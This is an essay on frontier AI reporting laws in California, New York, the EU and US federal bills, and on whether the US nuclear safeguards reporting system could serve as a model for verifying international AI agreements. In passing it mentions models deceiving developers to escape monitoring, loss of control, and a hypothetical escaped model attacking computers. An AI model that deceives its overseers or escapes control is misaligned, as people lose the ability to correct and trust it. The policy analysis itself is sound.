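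In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, whose cybersecurity provisions aim to expand *voluntary* oversight of the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) that the government gets early access to a model, for less than the 90 days in a draft, and that the order explicitly rules out licensing or approval before release. In practice the administration seems to have gone further since. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (the newsletter Transformer, 4 December 2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later President could drop these measures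 as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's.

### California and New York

States passed reporting laws while the federal government had none. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

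Much of what SB 53 requires is public. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around publishing such frameworks. The nuclear Regulations have no equivalent publication requirement, and a tube maker, for example, reports only to officials.

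Developers send other information confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

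A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, as an incident only if it results in death or injury. But a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable before anyone is hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53's fines, up to $1 million for each violation, apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would also have to report an incident, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. Large developers can be fined without the proof of wilfulness that the nuclear Act requires.

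New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must also file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

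### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider, which is the company that places the model on the European market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so they may have to give notice before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, but it still has to notify the Commission.

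Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, including the training compute and training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. For models with systemic risk, they must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines of two to 15 days for incident reports, depending on the harm.

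These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Negligence is enough for a fine, for example if a provider negligently gives the Commission a wrong figure for training compute.

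The Act's main gap concerns unreleased models. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission during training. A company that kept a powerful model for its own researchers could argue that it had no duty to report to the Commission, whereas California asks large developers about such use.

| | Nuclear Regulations | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
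|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since October 2008 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Companies, universities and others outside NRC and government locations | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
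| Trigger | A listed activity | More than 10²⁶ operations; some duties also need revenue above $500 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; some duties also need revenue above $500 million | More than 10²⁵ operations for notification |
| Content | Location, activity, rough production or project description | Safety framework, model reports, internal risks, incidents | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, ownership | Notification, technical documentation, serious incidents |
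| Deadline | 31 January each year | On release of a model; every three months for internal risks; 15 days for incidents | On release of a model; 72 hours for incidents | Two weeks for notification; incidents without undue delay |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | Incident and internal-risk reports exempt from public-records requests; redactions in published documents | Redactions in published documents | Officials must protect trade secrets |
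| Maximum penalty | $39,106 per violation, five years in prison, or both; only if wilful | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who receives the reports | BIS, then the IAEA after security review | State Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

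### Federal bills in December 2026

Each of the three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

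The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the 10²⁶ threshold and sorts developers by size over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. The spending test would cover a company that had spent billions before earning much, which a revenue test alone could miss. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it could not respond if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

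The July bill would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. Unlike in state law, stolen weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, found the same difference in an earlier federal draft. The July bill also covers models that deceive their developers, which the earlier draft left out.

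Large developers would have further duties under the July text:

- publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they followed it
- send the regulator a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- file a statement of their owners and contacts, renew it every year, and pay a fee

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, a private body that would judge whether their precautions were adequate and report at least every six months. A company could remove trade secrets and security details from what it published, but it would have to explain the omission and send the regulator the full text.

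The maximum penalty for most violations would be $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that reported an incident ten days late could therefore owe $10 million. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said a similar provision in the earlier draft would vastly expand the states' limits. The July bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

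Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave the evaluation to independent verification organisations. Reporting duties are less important in a licensing system, because a developer that wants a licence already has a reason to provide the evidence.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. The sponsors' outline included safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, so the government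 would depend less on what companies chose to report. It could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of this would start only 18 months after the bill became law, but the Secretary of Commerce would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

The sponsors have until the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must start again in the next Congress.

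### Whether federal law would replace state law

Earlier federal proposals might have removed state duties while adding national ones. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was more limited and would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for these developers.

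By December the sponsors had changed their position, and none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. A large developer might therefore have to report the same incident to the federal government, California and New York, each with a different deadline. The July bill would have partly addressed this, because state attorneys general could have asked to receive the federal reports.

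No government uses the reporting duties now in force to compile a declaration for an international body. California's reports go to a state office, and the European Commission collects information to enforce the EU's own law. BIS's 2024 rule would have kept companies' answers within the US government. The nearest international arrangement is a voluntary questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has offered AI companies since 2025. The organisation publishes their answers, but no government vouches for them or sends inspectors to check them.

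## Whether the nuclear system is a precedent for AI

No government yet collects reports from AI companies in order to send a declaration abroad. The American nuclear system does this for another industry, and the argument for copying it rests on six premises:

1. A government can compel private companies to report for an international purpose.
2. It can define reportable activities so that companies recognise them.
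3. It can keep a national security exclusion within limits.
4. The cost is tolerable.
5. International inspectors can visit companies without violating constitutional rights or exposing trade secrets.
6. The declaration gives other countries something they can check.

The nuclear record supports the premises about compulsion, definition and cost fairly well, and the one about inspections less well. It gives little reason to think that an exclusion stays within limits or that foreigners can check the result.

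### What researchers have proposed

Researchers who borrow from nuclear safeguards have mostly looked to the IAEA itself. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. One equivalent is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", in which a developer or data-centre operator would list its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. It is modelled on the itemised list of nuclear material that a plant must provide under safeguards. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because it would need a central body with the power to make companies report. Voluntary publication by developers is rated medium, and a public database of news, patents and shipping records is rated high.

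Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, began with what a country would need to prove. It would have to show that its declared uses of large clusters followed the rules, and that it had no undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent ways to check:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use
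- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Many of the technical tools do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a determined cheat.

The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside a monitored facility. The coalition would find existing chips partly through mandatory reporting, but also through supply-chain records, intelligence, power-consumption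 data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

Other proposals differ in how much they take from the nuclear model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the IAEA's full combination of inspections, cameras, sampling, satellite images and material accounting as a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with a compute threshold, above which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance. Harack, Trager and colleagues examine several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They made pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, according to IAPS, a think tank with two contributors to the report.

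The American Act seems to have played little part in this work. Krawec cites the IAEA's glossary and technical manuals but neither the Act nor the Regulations. The summary of Baker and colleagues' report and the introduction to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft do not mention the Act either. This omission matters because the Act offers an answer to the problem that led Krawec to rate hardware reports so low. The IAEA can't compel an American tube maker to report, but the US government can. An AI agreement could work the same way, with each member country requiring its companies to report under domestic law, so that no international body would need power over them.

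### Compelling companies to report

American law can require companies to report information that will go to an international body. To carry out the Additional Protocol, Congress created a domestic reporting duty with domestic penalties, even though the government sends the information to the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI developers also answered the mandatory survey that the Bureau of Industry and Security sent them in 2024, before the executive order behind it was revoked.

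The difficulty is political, because AI developers may resist reporting more than nuclear companies did. Few companies had to report under the nuclear Act, many of them already dealt with federal regulators, and their trade association expected little extra work. AI developers are richer and have more to lose from a leak, so they may react more like the drug industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American pharmaceutical companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. That convention still has no such protocol. Even without comparable opposition, the Additional Protocol took more than ten years to enter into force.

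Large AI developers already have to send confidential reports to California, so they can hardly object to government reporting in principle. They might well object, though, if a foreign rival could read the reports. A government could require domestic reporting first and agree later on what to send abroad. The United States did this on a small scale when it required the first nuclear reports five weeks before the Additional Protocol took effect.

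### Defining what to report

A training-compute threshold is easier to apply than much of the nuclear list, because a developer doesn't have to decide whether its work is "specifically related" to one of seven stages of a fuel cycle.

But a threshold can be clear to companies and still miss the models that matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. They describe models of this size as near the frontier in 2025, yet neither would have reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ or the American threshold of 10²⁶. They also expect models trained with a given amount of compute to keep getting more capable. Baker and colleagues add that even if inspectors could prove that a model used less than a certain amount of compute, someone would still have to work out whether that made it safe.

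The nuclear definitions have stayed useful for longer because centrifuge rotors still need much the same dimensions and materials as they did in 2008. A regulator could keep an AI threshold useful by lowering it every year or two. The nuclear system has a procedure for this kind of change, under which amendments to the protocol's technical lists take effect within four months. But each reduction in an AI threshold would require more companies to report, including some that had never dealt with the regulator.

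Research would be much harder to define. Scher and colleagues want to restrict some research on algorithms as well as large training runs, because a better algorithm can make up for a smaller cluster. The nuclear Regulations define the research they cover by its subject, and they exempt theoretical work. But at an AI company, one experiment on how models learn might be basic science, product development and a step towards superintelligence at once. Requiring companies to declare large clusters and training runs therefore seems workable, though extending the requirement to algorithm research probably isn't.

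### A developer with three clusters

Suppose an American developer owns three clusters, in Texas, Ohio and Virginia. It rents a third of the Virginia cluster to the Defense Department for classified work. The chips are equivalent to H100s and achieve 40% of their theoretical maximum speed in training. A yearly report modelled on the nuclear forms might look like this:

| | Texas | Ohio | Virginia |
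|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 300,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Theoretical maximum, operations per second | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Main use | Training | Running finished models for customers | Training on 100,000 chips; government work on 50,000 |
| Training runs above 10²⁶ operations | One, of 1.5 × 10²⁷ | None | One, of 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Dates of the run | 10 January to 4 June | | 1 August to 25 November |

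On this form, as on the nuclear ones, the developer gives locations, rough quantities and a short description. It doesn't have to give the model's weights, the training data or customers' names. The developer has to include Virginia even if it expects the government to remove it, because under the nuclear rules only the government can use the exclusion.

Officials then decide what to send abroad. The result depends on how far they take the exclusion:

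| What officials exclude | Chips in the declaration | Large training runs in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 50,000 chips used for classified work | 600,000 of 650,000 | Both |
| The whole Virginia cluster | 500,000 of 650,000 | Texas only |
| Virginia, and Texas because the military uses the model trained there | 200,000 of 650,000 | None |

If reviewers followed nuclear practice, they would probably remove the whole Virginia cluster from the declaration. Defense Department reviewers exclude a place when in doubt, and the government declares only places that it can let inspectors visit. A foreign reader would then learn that the developer has two clusters and completed one very large training run. The reader would not learn about the civil run in Virginia, which used four times the threshold amount of compute, and would not be told that anything was missing.

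Excluding Texas as well would be hard to justify. The Defense Department's definition covers the department's own activities, and a commercial training run isn't one of them, even if the military later buys access to the model. But the definition also covers places the department has funded, so the case for exclusion would be much stronger if the department had paid for part of the run.

This exclusion matters more for AI than for nuclear power because the same few AI companies lead in both civil and military work. A tube maker with a Navy workshop next door is unusual, and omitting its entry hardly changes the nuclear declaration. In AI, the Defense Department announced contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If every leading AI developer does some classified work, an exclusion modeled on the nuclear one could remove most of what other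 countries want to know.

Negotiators could limit the damage by requiring governments to state how many chips they had excluded, but not where the chips were or what they were used for. They could also cap the excluded share, or require developers to put classified work in separate buildings so that Virginia's 100,000 civil chips stayed in the declaration. Each measure would have drawbacks for the military, and the Defense Department might refuse to publish even a total, because it would show how much computing power the armed forces use.

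Limits on the exclusion would harm the department less than it might think. A data centre with 150,000 chips is hard to hide from satellites. If a rival's analysts saw a large cluster in Virginia that the declaration didn't mention, they would probably guess that it was a military site. Declaring a total would reveal less about any one place. An exclusion could therefore have limits, but negotiators would have to write them, because the nuclear text contains none.

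### What the report would cost

If its forms were as short as the nuclear ones, the developer would spend about 23 hours a year reporting its three clusters and two training runs. By BIS's averages, the tube maker needs 215 minutes for its three forms, and describing a research project takes 360 minutes. At 215 minutes for each cluster and 360 for each training run, the total is 1,365 minutes.

The 2024 proposal would have taken much longer, about 333 hours a year for each company if 15 had to report.

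| | Nuclear forms | BIS proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | One | Up to four |
| Hours a year | 23 | 333 |
| Cost at $44.64 an hour, the 2008 rate | About $1,000 | About $15,000 |
| Cost at $300 an hour | About $6,800 | About $100,000 |

More frequent reporting explains only part of the difference, since four short reports a year would take just 91 hours. Most of the rest presumably comes from the questions about safety tests and security, which engineers and lawyers have to answer. The $300 rate is a guess at what such people cost, and the figure of 333 hours depends on 15 companies sharing BIS's total of 5,000. If only five companies had exceeded the thresholds, each would have spent 1,000 hours.

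The conclusion still holds despite these doubts. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the developer's 650,000 chips would have cost around $20 billion. Even if inspectors also visited each cluster once a year, and each visit took the 576 hours that BIS assumed for a nuclear visit, the total would be just over 2,000 hours, roughly one employee's working year.

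As in the nuclear system, companies would worry most about losing their secrets, and the government's security review could easily cost more than the companies' paperwork.

More organizations would bear the costs if governments adopted a threshold as low as 16 chips, because many universities and medium-sized businesses would own that many. If 10,000 of them filed a form as short as the tube maker's, together they would spend about 36,000 hours a year, worth $1.6 million at the 2008 rate, which is still affordable. The regulator would have more trouble finding the owners who didn't report, a problem BIS already has with unknown laboratories.

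### Inspectors in a data centre

The Fourth Amendment allows occasional visits to declared data centres if the government uses a neutral method to choose which ones to visit. Under managed access, staff could cover screens and remove papers.

An inspector can count the tubes in a factory or the chips in a data centre, but counting chips would only confirm the developer's inventory. It would not show what the chips had been used for, because a chip that is training a new model looks just like one that is answering customers' questions. Checking that would require data from the machines themselves, which is also the data the developer most needs to protect. Someone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product, whereas a visitor who learned a zirconium plant's output would still not have the plant.

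Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. An agreement might therefore not have to wait for better technology, but its inspections would be more intrusive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. It also relies on challenge inspections, which could fail in the United States if the government lacked evidence to show a judge.

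A company might accept permanent inspectors as a condition of a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. But those inspectors are American officials, and the Additional Protocol gives no example of foreign inspectors staying on private premises for months. The nearest nuclear comparison for the AI plans is therefore the IAEA's routine safeguards at plants that handle uranium, which it has applied to very few American companies.

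Technology might eventually ease the conflict. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet devices that would analyse a cluster's activity and report only whether it matches the declaration. They warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board that also calls for ways to verify claims about AI without undermining confidentiality or competition. Until such devices exist, the nuclear precedent supports short visits to check an inventory, which would give a rival only part of the information it wanted.

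### What another country could check

A foreign government could check some of the developer's declaration from a distance. Satellite images would show whether the Texas and Ohio data centres existed and were about the size declared. The government could also compare the declared number of chips with a rough total from chip sales, much as the IAEA compares one country's export reports with another's import records. This comparison should work better for AI chips than for most goods, because only a few companies make them.

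Checking the training runs is much harder, because nothing in AI works quite like nuclear material accounting. Uranium that enters a plant and doesn't leave it must still be there. The Texas cluster, running all year at 40% of its maximum, could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations. The declared run accounts for 1.5 × 10²⁷. The remaining 2.3 × 10²⁷ might have been used for small experiments, for serving customers or for a second large run that the developer didn't report, and some chips may have stood idle.

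Even the total is uncertain, because it depends on how efficiently the cluster works. If the chips achieved 30% of their maximum, the cluster would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and at 50% it would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷. The difference is nineteen times the American reporting threshold, so several reportable runs could go unnoticed. As a remedy, Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting*, in which sensors would estimate how much work a cluster had done and a separate set of trusted chips would repeat parts of the declared training to check that it happened as claimed. They say more research is needed on how to estimate a cluster's efficiency and relate it to measurements such as power use.

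In a reporting system for AI, chips can take the role of uranium, because inspectors can count them and factories can record each new one. Hardware declarations would therefore be the easiest kind to check, but they would show only which models a country could train, not which ones it had trained.

The nuclear timetable is also far too slow for AI. The Texas run ended on 4 June, the company's report would be due the following 31 January, and the declaration would go out on 15 May. Other countries would learn of the run more than eleven months after it finished and sixteen months after it began. The developer might have replaced the model by then. Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have reported the planned run by the 15 October before it began, but only to BIS.

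The security review causes much of the delay, so faster reports from companies wouldn't be enough. The Defense Department may take up to 60 days to review entries, and Congress must have 60 days' notice before the President adds a place to the declaration. One after the other, these steps could take 120 days, about a month longer than a quarterly reporting period. Krawec notes that the IAEA also has a voluntary scheme that lets countries report every quarter or every month. An AI agreement could use the same frequency, but only if the agencies cleared most entries in advance or agreed on categories that needed no review.

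The most important difference is how much other countries need to trust the declaration. The United States volunteered its nuclear declaration, and no country's security depended on whether it was complete. An AI declaration between rivals would be evidence that one side was not secretly racing ahead. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties don't trust each other, so they give special weight to the checks that the United States and China would each make independently. The US nuclear declaration, which the government can edit without notice, was never meant to provide that kind of evidence.

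Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because the IAEA accounts for their nuclear material and an undeclared plant could put them in breach of the treaty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cautions that even in these countries, enforcement has remained difficult at times of geopolitical tension.

An unverified declaration might still be worth having. It would commit a government to specific statements that a whistleblower, a satellite image or a later inspection could contradict. It would also give officials practice in collecting the information and a baseline for a stronger agreement. But neither government could safely slow its own work because of such a declaration.

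### What there would be to implement

The nuclear Act implemented a detailed international text, but the United States and China have no such text for AI. Their commitments so far come from two meetings between President Trump and President Xi Jinping.

At their first meeting, in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments published the agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese list of outcomes, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers both in one short item and contains nothing about declarations, thresholds or inspections. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear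 which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models. This could help the two countries agree on what a safety report should contain, but the dialogue is an exchange between experts and doesn't require either government to disclose a particular company's results.

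The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that he had rejected global regulation.

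Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement, and neither side has explained how one would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Company reports would in any case be a poor way to check a rule about how armed forces use AI, and an exclusion like the one in the American nuclear system would leave the relevant activities out of a declaration altogether.

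So the incident channel is the only one of these commitments that a reporting law could help carry out today. American officials can warn Beijing about an incident at a private company only if they know about it, and no federal law yet requires AI companies to tell them. California receives such reports but has no part in the channel. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its 72-hour reporting duty would fill this gap.

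The nuclear system would be a useful guide to how such a law could be organised, with a domestic duty on companies, one agency to collect the reports and a security check before anything goes abroad. But its timetable would be too slow for an emergency. Nuclear reviewers have weeks, whereas if a model escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers in the United States and China, US officials would have hours to decide what to tell China. They would need to settle in advance what they could always share, such as the type of attack and how to stop it.

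A yearly declaration of clusters and training runs would need a new agreement, and current US policy gives China little reason to agree to one. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. If China declared where its chips were, it would help the United States enforce those restrictions. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expected them to deal with unresolved tariff issues.
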